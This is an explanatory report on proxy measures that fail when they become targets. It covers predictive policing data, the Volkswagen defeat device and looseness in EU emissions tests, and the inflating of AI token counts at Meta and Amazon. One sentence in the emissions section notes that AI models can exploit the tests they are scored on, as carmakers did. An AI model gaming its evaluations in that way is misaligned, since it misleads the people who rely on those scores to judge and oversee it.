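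Reporting can also respond to policing. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) summarises evidence that residents report more when they regard the police as just and legitimate, and that this matters more than whether they think the police are effective. Heavy-handed patrols could therefore reduce reports and make a district look safer than it is, the opposite of the urn's error. Under-reporting also does not follow a simple racial pattern. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44 per cent of assaults in which both people were Black, and between 25 and 33 per cent of other assaults.

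Older methods share the problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and compared PredPol's algorithm with conventional hot spot maps. Both developed feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime on average in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five, but its bias grew faster. In some scenarios the patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods. The simulation gave every neighbourhood the same 40 per cent reporting rate, so its results leave out the errors found in Bogotá. Still, a city that replaced its software with a map of last month's crimes would probably not avoid a feedback loop.

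### Field trials

The strongest evidence in PredPol's favour comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol. The trial randomly assigned them either the algorithm's boxes or a police analyst's, and they did not know which. With an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's boxes and 3.5 per cent with the analysts'. Only the algorithm's result was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that it did better than the analysts.

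Brantingham and colleagues, whose team included founders of PredPol, then compared arrests under the two methods. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly. Roughly twice as many arrests occurred inside the boxes on days when the algorithm chose them, which the researchers attribute to higher crime in those boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were about equal in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third.

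This is decent evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than analysts' maps did. Both could still have been biased, because the analysts also relied on police information. Dividing arrests by recorded crime assumes that the records correctly show where crime happens, which is the point in dispute. Because the methods alternated by day in the same divisions, the trial could not show how either would affect the records over several years.

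Results elsewhere vary. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that predictive policing reduced crime. A trial in Pittsburgh found that serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in chronic ones, and did not move to nearby streets. Officers there made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, a rate at which arrests would add almost nothing to the data used for later predictions.

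Deterrence also reverses the feedback. If patrols prevent crimes, police record fewer incidents where they patrol, and the forecast should gradually move elsewhere. The records are then misleading in a different way, because the patrols have made a dangerous area look safe.

### Accuracy in use

The Markup obtained 5.9 million real PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. Neighbourhoods with more predictions tended to have more Black, Latino and poor residents, but the predictions alone don't establish how much of this pattern came from real differences in crime. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrests in predicted areas were no more common on days with a prediction than on other days. Officers may have ignored the software, or followed it without arresting more people. Neither explanation suggests a strong feedback loop in which predictions increase arrests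 and those arrests shape later predictions.

The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) measured accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey, where the police had bought the software but hardly used it. This was convenient for the test, because patrols could not have prevented many of the predicted crimes. The reporters set aside the few boxes that officers had visited and checked the other 23,631 predictions against crime reports from ten months of 2018:

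| Predicted crime | Predictions | Crimes reported | Crimes predicted | Successful predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

The success rates are very low partly because there were far more predictions than crimes. With 5,722 predictions and 139 robberies and assaults, even a forecast that matched every crime once would have succeeded only 2.4 per cent of the time. The share of crimes predicted is more informative, at 14 per cent for robberies and assaults and 7 per cent for burglaries. A fair assessment would also compare the predictions with the places officers would have chosen without the software. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which dropped the software, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

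All these figures measure success against reported crime. A forecast that perfectly reproduced each district's reporting habits would score very well, just as the hospital algorithm accurately predicted costs for patients whose needs it underestimated.

### Who still uses it

PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product, but said it had not bought the code for the prediction model. In a later press release, SoundThinking said its patrol software, ResourceRouter, had more than doubled its number of customers in 2024, and named the police in South Bend and East Chicago, Indiana, as users. The company credited the software with reducing violent crime in South Bend but gave no trial or accuracy figures. R Street Institute's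 *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review from July 2026, describes the evidence for hot spots policing as among the strongest in criminology and the results of place-based prediction as mixed.

Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that 32 British police forces had used geographic crime prediction or profiling. The count includes past use, so it does not show how many forces still do this. Kent Police, the first British force to try PredPol, had cancelled its contract years earlier because it struggled to show that the software reduced crime. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that Avon and Somerset Police built at least 23 predictive models, many of which scored people instead of places. Bristol City Council had stopped using two of them by June 2023, after staff lost confidence in the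 scores.

The British government is moving towards wider police use of AI. It has set up a National Centre for AI in Policing and announced a £4 million real-time crime map of England and Wales. The College of Policing, which sets police standards there, is examining about 100 AI tools already in use, including some for predictive policing, and intends to spread those that pass its tests. Testing tools that forecast where crime will happen against police records alone would miss the errors found in Bogotá. To detect them, the college would also need victim surveys large enough to compare individual districts.

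## Laboratory tests of car emissions

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model, it has to show in a laboratory that the car meets the legal emissions limits. The instruments there are very accurate, but regulators want low emissions over years of ordinary driving, and a half-hour laboratory test is only a proxy for that. Volkswagen deliberately made its test results misleading by programming its cars to recognise the test. Carmakers also legally used flexibility in the rules to get results that were less representative of ordinary driving, and owners of plug-in hybrids widened the gap by charging their cars less than regulators had assumed.

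### Driving on rollers

Europeans call the official procedure *type approval*. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a speed profile, which gives the required speed at each moment, while instruments measure the exhaust. The rules also set the laboratory temperature and how technicians prepare the car. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues describe the main American profile, FTP-75, which imitates a town trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 mph.

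California's disengagement rates were hard to compare because each company chose its own roads. A fixed profile solves that problem, and publishing it allows an independent laboratory to repeat the test. Engineers can also see from the published profile exactly which conditions count.

Cleaning diesel exhaust has drawbacks that owners notice. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. Some cars trap nitrogen oxides in a catalyst instead, and the engine has to burn extra fuel every few minutes to clear it. An engineer who knows the test conditions can accept these drawbacks during the test and avoid them on the road.

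The practice, known as "cycle beating", is older than the Volkswagen scandal. In the early 1990s, American laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors fixed a stalling problem in Cadillacs by making the fuel mixture richer whenever the air conditioning was on. This raised carbon monoxide above the limit in conditions the test left out. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. AI models can exploit the tests they are scored on in a similar way.

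### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

A *defeat device* is hardware or software that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect in normal use. American law allows a few exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. Its engineers realised they could not meet the stricter limit on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers, so they used software to pass the test. The company sold about 590,000 cars with this software in the United States. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

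Contag and colleagues worked out the logic from the engine control software, which Bosch supplied and carmakers adjusted for each model. The software started each trip in the clean mode needed for the test, then tracked the distance and time travelled. It stored the greatest and smallest distances a car could plausibly have covered by any given time in each of up to seven known test profiles. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every profile, the software switched to the dirtier road mode.

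FTP-75 covers 17.8 kilometres in 1,877 seconds. A car on a motorway at 110 km/h covers about 57 kilometres in the same time, so it is clearly not running that test. If the software mistook an ordinary trip for a test, the car would merely run clean for longer than necessary, but mistaking a test for an ordinary trip could have exposed the fraud.

Parts began to fail around 2012, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that running in clean mode for longer was straining them. In 2014 they reversed the logic, so that cars started in road mode and switched to clean mode only when the software recognised a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, because a driver has little reason to turn it during a test on rollers. Volkswagen told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

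This was the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Better laboratory instruments would not have revealed it, because the cars really were clean during the tests.

### The road tests that exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. The project was small, with an award of about $69,387 according to the researchers who carried it out (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

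Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, report the results for three cars. The researchers fitted each car with a portable instrument that measured its exhaust, then drove it on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. California's regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers. The American limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre:

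| Car | On rollers | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, about 0.4 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No result reported | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

Car A's nitrogen oxide emissions were roughly 30 to 70 times as high on the road as on rollers in the laboratory. The road tests started with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, because a cold start usually increases nitrogen oxides. Carder, one of the researchers, said in a statement from West Virginia University (2017) that road results three or four times as high as the laboratory's would not have surprised him, but that a factor of 20 suggested a different strategy for controlling emissions.

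Cars A and B were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms. Three cars are too few to support conclusions about diesels in general, and the researchers drew none. But the results led regulators to question Volkswagen, which for more than 18 months blamed innocent technical problems. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency formally accused it in September 2015. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion.

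Road tests can also miss excess emissions. Car B stayed below the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on, so a tester who drove only in those conditions would have passed it.

Other companies besides Volkswagen also had large gaps between laboratory and road emissions. ICCT's *Real-world exhaust emissions from modern diesel cars* (2014) found that diesels approved under Euro 6, the newest European standard at the time, emitted on average seven times the limit on the road. A few did much better, so the technology for cleaner diesels already existed. Contag and colleagues later searched 926 versions of engine control software, mostly from the Volkswagen group, and found potential defeat devices in 406.

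They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. Its software began clearing the nitrogen oxide catalyst less often about 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, while the European laboratory test at the time lasted about 20 minutes. This timer could work without detecting a bench test, which Fiat Chrysler had said its diesels had no mechanism to do.

The boundary between cheating and legal design was less clear than Volkswagen's case suggests. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan, and many carmakers claimed that their devices fell under the legal exceptions. ICCT (2016) found that the American and European definitions of a defeat device were effectively identical, but that the enforcement rules differed. Manufacturers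 applying for approval in the United States had to list and justify every device that altered the emission controls. The European Union's highest court has since interpreted the ban on defeat devices to cover some strategies that manufacturers had openly described.

### Legal slack in the carbon dioxide test

Laboratory tests increasingly understated cars' carbon dioxide emissions, even without secret software. Since 2009 the EU has limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in the laboratory. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares the laboratory figures with fuel records that German drivers entered on a website. Cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4 per cent more on the road than in the test, and those registered in 2016 emitted about 37 per cent more.

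The test throughout that period was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which left manufacturers considerable freedom. The laboratory could be from 20 to 30°C, and a warmer engine uses less fuel. Technicians could fully charge the battery beforehand, so the engine did not have to charge it during the test. The driver could deviate from the speed profile by 2 km/h. A manufacturer could declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4 per cent below the measured one.

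Small allowances add up. Suppose a manufacturer finds ten legal adjustments, each of which lowers the result by 3 per cent:

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

A car that emits 100 g/km without the adjustments gets an official figure of 74 g/km with them, and its road emissions exceed that figure by 36 per cent. The ten adjustments are hypothetical, but they show how a gap as large as the one in 2016 could arise without any single large distortion.

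Tolerances may not have caused all of the growth in the gap. Carmakers also added technology that saves more fuel in the test than on the road, such as systems that switch the engine off at a standstill, and drivers may have used air conditioning more. The gentle acceleration in the test's speed profile cannot explain the growth by itself, because the profile stayed the same.

From September 2017, the EU gradually replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a more realistic speed profile and stricter conditions. Among German cars from 2018, the ICCT found a gap between official and real-world figures of 33 per cent for cars tested under the NEDC and 8 per cent for those tested under the WLTP. Most of the old gap therefore came from the test procedure, though this comparison cannot separate the effect of the tolerances from that of the unrealistic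 speed profile.

The gap then began to grow again, as one would expect if manufacturers were learning to do well in the new test. The ICCT put it at about 14 per cent for cars from 2022. Díaz and colleagues, using different conversion factors and filters, calculated 11 to 12 per cent for 2021 to 2023, but also found an upward trend.

Climate policy depends on how much emissions on the road have fallen. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the average official emissions of new cars in the EU fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while their emissions on the road fell by only 15 per cent. Excluding zero-emission cars, the estimated reductions were 16 per cent in official emissions and 1 per cent on the road.

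The road estimates probably understate the reductions somewhat. They rely on the German drivers' records for 2018 and on meters in the cars from 2021 onwards. For combustion cars, the meters show a gap between official and road emissions about seven percentage points larger than the records do. If the records understated road emissions by as much in 2018, the real reductions would be about 20 per cent for all new cars and 7 per cent excluding zero-emission cars. Even then, cars with engines would have achieved well under half of their official improvement on the road.

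### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

A plug-in hybrid has a combustion engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. Its emissions depend mostly on how often the owner does so, which no laboratory can measure. Regulators therefore use a *utility factor*, an assumed share of driving on electricity, which rises with the car's electric range. In simplified form:

official CO₂ = UF × CO₂ on battery + (1 − UF) × CO₂ with battery empty

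Suppose a car emits nothing while it runs on its battery and 140 g/km once the battery is empty. With an assumed electric share of 80 per cent, its official figure is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 140 = 28 g/km

If its owner actually drives only 30 per cent of the distance on electricity, the result is

0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 140 = 98 g/km

The official figure is too low by a factor of 3.5 even if both laboratory measurements are perfectly accurate and no manufacturer manipulates anything.

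An electric share of 30 per cent is realistic. In *Regulatorischer Anpassungsbedarf bei Plug-in-Hybrid-Fahrzeugen in Europa*, Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2025) estimate the real share at 27 to 31 per cent, using data from the fuel meters required in new EU cars since 2021. Plug-in hybrids burned an average of 5.9 litres per 100 kilometres, compared with 7.0 for new combustion cars.

*Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the environmental group Transport & Environment, reports official and road emissions from the same monitoring programme. Cars registered in 2023 average 28 g/km officially, as in the example, but 138 g/km on the road. Correcting the electric share in the example accounts for 70 g/km of this 110 g/km gap. The remaining 40 g/km must come from higher emissions than the example allows for. Engines use more fuel on real roads than in the test,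 and many plug-in hybrids start the engine for extra power even when the battery is charged. *Why the actual fuel consumption of plug-in hybrids is often higher* (2026), from the Swiss research institute Empa, also lists outside temperature, driving style and vehicle weight as causes.

The meters allowed Díaz and colleagues to compare plug-in hybrids with other cars that have engines. Their analysis covers about 8 million cars, and the table gives the percentage by which road emissions exceeded the official figures:

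| Year of registration | Combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

Part of the increase in the percentage gap for plug-in hybrids arises because the gap is measured against a falling official figure. In the example, raising the utility factor from 80 to 90 per cent halves the official figure to 14 g/km. A manufacturer that fits a larger battery gets a higher utility factor even if owners don't charge more often. Between cars registered in 2023 and 2024, the official average fell from 28 to 24 g/km while road emissions rose from 138 to 145 g/km. The percentage gap grew from 386 to 500 per cent, but the absolute gap grew by a tenth, from 110 to 121 g/km.

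The absolute gap between real-world and official emissions matters more for the climate than the percentage gap. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) gives an average gap of 99 g/km for 2021 to 2023 and about 840,000 new plug-in hybrids a year. Over an assumed lifetime of 240,000 kilometres, each year's new cars will emit about 20 million tonnes more carbon dioxide than their official figures imply. At 145 g/km, plug-in hybrids emit 14 per cent less than combustion cars, a much smaller reduction than the official figures suggest.

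### Using road data to correct the official figures

The EU has changed its rules in response to each problem. Since 2017, manufacturers have had to test new models for nitrogen oxides on the road with portable instruments, as West Virginia University did. This makes it much harder for a car to pass by detecting that it is in a laboratory. The road test does not set the official carbon dioxide figure, for which the main safeguards are the WLTP and the fuel meters.

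The meters record a car's total fuel use and distance, so nobody has to choose a typical trip. Coverage is incomplete because most of the data come from cars that visit a workshop. Díaz and colleagues had data for about 42 per cent of the relevant cars registered in 2021 but only 13 per cent of those from 2023, though weighting made the sample closely resemble the whole fleet. All the data published by June 2026 came through manufacturers, who have an interest in the result. National authorities have collected readings at vehicle inspections since 2023, which could provide an independent check. New models approved under the Euro 7 standard, which began to apply on 29 November 2026, must send their readings wirelessly.

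Regulators could use the readings to tighten a manufacturer's target whenever its gap grows. EU law requires the European Commission to assess such a mechanism by the end of 2026, for use from 2030. Díaz and colleagues argue that the data are already good enough to start in 2027.

The Commission also decided to lower the utility factors in two steps. The first applied to new models in 2025 and existing ones in 2026 (T&E, 2025). The newest road data, which the European Environment Agency (2026) published in September, cover 2024, so nobody can yet measure the effect. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, projected that the gap would fall from about 300 to 200 per cent by 2027.

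Carmakers opposed the second step, due on 29 November 2026. *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), a letter from European car and parts makers to the Commission's president, asks for a freeze and argues for rules that do not favour one technology. Horse Powertrain, which makes engines and hybrid systems, predicts "dramatic consequences" for the industry in *How tighter PHEV utility factor requirements will harm the auto industry*.

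The utility factor matters because manufacturers use plug-in hybrids to offset other cars. If a company sells equal numbers of the plug-in hybrid in the example and a combustion car with an official figure of 150 g/km, its average is 89 g/km with a utility factor of 80 per cent and 124 g/km with a factor of 30 per cent. ecomento's *Neue Emissionsberechnung für Plug-in-Hybride soll erst 2030 kommen* (2026) explains that a lower factor would force the company to sell more electric cars to meet the same target.

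On 28 November 2026, a day before the deadline, the Commission proposed postponing the second step until 1 January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Fakti's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* reports that the change would apply retroactively from 29 November, and that member states and the European Parliament can still object. From 2030 the Commission would regularly update the factors using road data. VDA, the German carmakers' association, welcomed the delay but complained that it would end too soon for manufacturers to plan with confidence, while T&E wants the correction to go ahead.

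The Commission argues that the delay will let manufacturers invest in better plug-in hybrids and encourage longer electric ranges. A longer range allows more electric driving, and manufacturers fairly point out that they cannot make customers plug in. But manufacturers already get credit for electric driving that does not happen, and the latest figures give little reason to expect longer ranges alone to close the gap.

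Manufacturers also have some control over the outcome, because they decide when the engine starts. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, proposes requiring an electric range of at least 100 kilometres and software that uses electricity wherever possible. Manufacturers would pay penalties if their cars, which now average 145 g/km, emitted more than, for example, 10 g/km on the road.

Plug-in hybrids made up 10.8 per cent of new car sales in the first ten months of 2026, up from 9.4 per cent in 2025, according to Infostart's *Haladékot kapnak a plug-in hibridek az EU-tól* (2026). If the proposal passes, manufacturers will calculate the official emissions of a long-range model sold in 2029 using the 2025 utility factors, even though regulators will have eight years of on-road readings by then.

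## Activity counts in software work done with AI

The EU can compare a car's official emissions with its fuel meter readings. Software companies have no comparable measure of the value of an engineer's work, but they log almost everything engineers do, including how much AI they use. In 2026, employees at Amazon and Meta ran AI needlessly to climb internal rankings. Even where nobody manipulated the numbers, there is much clearer evidence that AI has increased the amount of code companies write than that it has increased the amount of software they finish.

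### How companies came to count tokens

A *token* is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes, about four characters long by OpenAI's estimate. AI companies usually charge by the token, so their customers have usage figures from the start. Many companies also track the share of new code that AI wrote and the number of *pull requests*, which are sets of edits that engineers submit for review before merging them into the main program.

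Managers had a sensible reason to start by measuring usage. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* explains that companies assumed heavy use would make staff better at working with AI and help them find valuable applications. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, says in Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Token counts are a fair measure of whether staff are trying the tools, but managers also began to treat them as a sign of productivity.

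Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. In May 2025, Jacobs reported in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* that AI had suggested more than 30 per cent of Google's code.

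The share of code written by AI is calculated from the amount of code, whether or not the program needs it. If a team writes 1,000 lines by hand and has AI add 3,000 more, the share is 75 per cent. An engineer who replaces 500 confusing lines with 50 clear ones improves the program but adds very little to a count of code written.

### The rankings at Meta and Amazon

In April 2026 The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a ranking of colleagues by token use. The ranking, called Claudeonomics after Anthropic's AI model Claude, gave its top users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it covered more than 85,000 employees, who used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of roughly 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion.

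If that user's total covered the same 30 days, it averaged about 108,000 tokens a second, faster than anyone can read. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can run in parallel and reread the same files at each step, so the count can grow very large without anyone looking at the results. Some employees left agents working for hours to raise their totals. Munis estimates that the top user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens, although AI companies often charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

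The ranking was taken down two days after the report because, according to a notice on the page, its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had removed it voluntarily and not at the company's request. The Information (2026) reported that by June, Meta was planning to limit employees' token use because its AI costs had reached billions of dollars.

The Financial Times reported on 12 May that Amazon employees were using an internal tool called MeshClaw to run agents on unnecessary tasks. Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several said they believed managers were watching the figures. 404 Media later spoke to employees who admitted cheating to climb another ranking, KiroRank. One did so after management complained that they weren't using AI enough.

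Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May and announced to staff that the ranking had achieved its aim of encouraging AI use. But Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees that inflated token use had created extra costs, according to the Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. A spokesperson said that a group of employees had built KiroRank and had never meant it to promote "the use of AI for usage's sake", according to Mediaweek. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that only some employees had used the ranking, which was still a trial version, and that the company tracked tokens to understand cost and efficiency.

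This reporting is good evidence that gaming happened, because some of the people involved admitted it, but it doesn't establish how much of either company's token use was wasted. In new guidance for engineers that Amazon published in October, vice-president Terk Terkowitz called counts of tokens and lines of code "deeply flawed" as measures of productivity. But *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that Terkowitz also wrote that the company's AI adoption metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter".

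Both statements can be true. Imagine 1,000 engineers, of whom 990 use AI honestly and ten leave agents running all night to inflate their token counts. Across all 1,000, engineers who use more tokens may well produce more. But the ten cheats could be the ten heaviest users, so a manager who rewarded the top ten would reward only cheating.

Terkowitz suggests comparing people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use and checking whether the heavier users' output has risen to match. This avoids the most extreme totals, but good engineers may use more AI, which would make the tool's contribution look larger than it is.

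### Why faster coding may not speed up delivery

Even useful AI-written code may not reach customers much sooner. Suppose a new feature takes 100 working days from idea to release, with 30 spent on coding and 70 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI doubles the speed of coding, that stage takes 15 days and the whole project takes 85. Delivery is then about 18 per cent faster (100/85 ≈ 1.18).

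Computer engineers know the general formula as *Amdahl's law*:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time spent on coding and s is how many times faster coding becomes. With p at 0.3, coding ten times as fast makes delivery 1.37 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times as fast, because the other stages still take 70% of the original time. AI may shorten those stages too, but a count of code cannot show whether it has.

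The formula also assumes that faster coding leaves the other stages unchanged, whereas in practice it gives reviewers more to read. Consider a team whose reviewers can handle ten changes a day. If changes arrive at random and the time each one needs also varies randomly, the standard formula for a simple queue gives:

average days in review = 1 / (daily capacity − daily submissions)

| Changes submitted per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time in review |
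|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.6 | 96% | 2.5 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |

A 20 per cent increase in submissions, from 8 to 9.6 a day, makes reviews take five times as long. If the 100-day feature consists of ten changes, and each must pass review before work on the next begins, total review time rises from 5 days to 25. Coding takes 15 fewer days but review takes 20 more, so the feature now takes 105 days.

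The same team merges 20 per cent more changes a day because its reviewers had capacity to spare. It may also finish more features a month, since it has more in progress, but each one reaches customers later. A manager who looked only at merged changes would see an improvement. If engineers doubled their submissions to 16 a day, the backlog would grow by six changes a day until the team found more reviewers or checked the code less carefully.

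### More code, but not clearly more finished software

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University examined what happened at more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. They used records from Jellyfish, a platform that tracks engineering work, covering more than 700,000 employees. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives the average changes after companies introduced AI coding agents:

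| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Time from submitting a request to merging it | +49% |
| Reviewers' comments per request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Rate of completing tasks and major features | No statistically significant change |

*AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reports that the time to merge a request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The share of requests in which reviewers asked for revisions nearly doubled. AI tools helped with reviewing but wrote only 23.3 per cent of the comments.

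With 23 per cent more requests and 14 per cent more reviewers, each reviewer had about 8 per cent more requests to handle. In the queue example, raising submissions by 8 per cent from eight a day makes reviews take 47 per cent longer, close to the observed 49 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the requests also needed more comments and revisions.

Chen and Stratton did not assign AI to companies at random, so other changes around the time of adoption could have affected the results. A statistically insignificant change is also consistent with a modest improvement. The number of completed tasks is itself a proxy because each team decides what counts as a completed task, although the researchers found no change in the tasks' size or complexity. The data end in March 2026, and AI models have improved considerably since then.

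A survey by Atlassian found a similar pattern. TechRadar's *'Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner'* reports that 87 per cent of developers said AI helps them write and ship code faster, but 72 per cent said they face as much friction as before, or more, across the whole process. Three in five said that using AI counted in itself as a positive metric. Atlassian sells project management software and so has a commercial interest in problems outside coding, which makes its survey weaker evidence than the Jellyfish records.

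### Developers who believed they were faster

Engineers can be very wrong about how much time AI saves them, as a 2025 trial showed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each one.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

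A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results alongside the earlier one:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten developers from the original trial, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

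The new estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

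A trial can miss a large benefit if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but 2 hours each with AI. All ten would take 120 hours by hand and 84 with AI, a saving of 30 per cent. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving.

METR thinks its late-2025 figures probably understate the benefit of AI, and that AI saved developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier. The original result is out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers' speed, but it is still good evidence that programmers can misjudge how fast they work.

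That matters for surveys such as one METR (2026) published in May. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year before. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Code and progress at AI companies

Companies that develop AI use coding agents heavily and have a strong interest in knowing whether the agents speed up their research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates from this increase that coding agents had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

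If every research project still needed the same amount of code, eight times as much code would mean eight times as many projects. But the gain could be much smaller if agents write longer programs, or if researchers now ask for code they would once have considered not worth writing.

A company could track how fast its models improve instead of counting code, but the result might still be ambiguous. Suppose AI comes to write most of the company's code while its models keep improving at the same rate as before. AI may be contributing little, or progress might have slowed without it, perhaps because each new improvement is harder to find. To tell which, the company would need to know how fast its models would have improved without AI, just as the employment agency needs to know how many visitors would have found jobs anyway. The company can't work this out from the share of code written by AI.

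### DORA and SPACE

Software engineers had alternatives to activity counts long before these rankings. The best known come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google. Its four main measures cover both the speed of delivery and the reliability of what a team delivers, and each has an obvious loophole:

| Measure | What a team records | A way to improve only the figure |
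|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often it releases changes | Split one release into several |
| Lead time for changes | Time from committing code, or saving it to the project's shared record, to releasing it | Commit code only when it is nearly ready |
| Change failure rate | Share of releases that need urgent repair | Add trivial releases that cannot fail |
| Recovery time | Time taken to repair a failed release | Declare the problem solved too early |

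DORA has since added a rework rate, the share of a team's releases that are unplanned fixes for faults. These measures would capture much of what token counts leave out. A review queue lengthens lead time, and careless AI-written code should raise the failure rate. But lead time starts only when an engineer commits code, so it excludes the weeks a team may spend deciding what to build.

A team that makes ten releases a month, two of which fail, has a failure rate of 20 per cent. If it splits each release into five and the same two faults occur, it has 50 releases and a failure rate of 4 per cent, although customers experience the same number of failures. Small releases are good practice, because engineers can find a fault more easily among fewer changes. A manager therefore cannot tell from the figures alone whether a team is working better or only counting differently. DORA's own guidance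 cites Goodhart's law and warns managers against turning the measures into targets.

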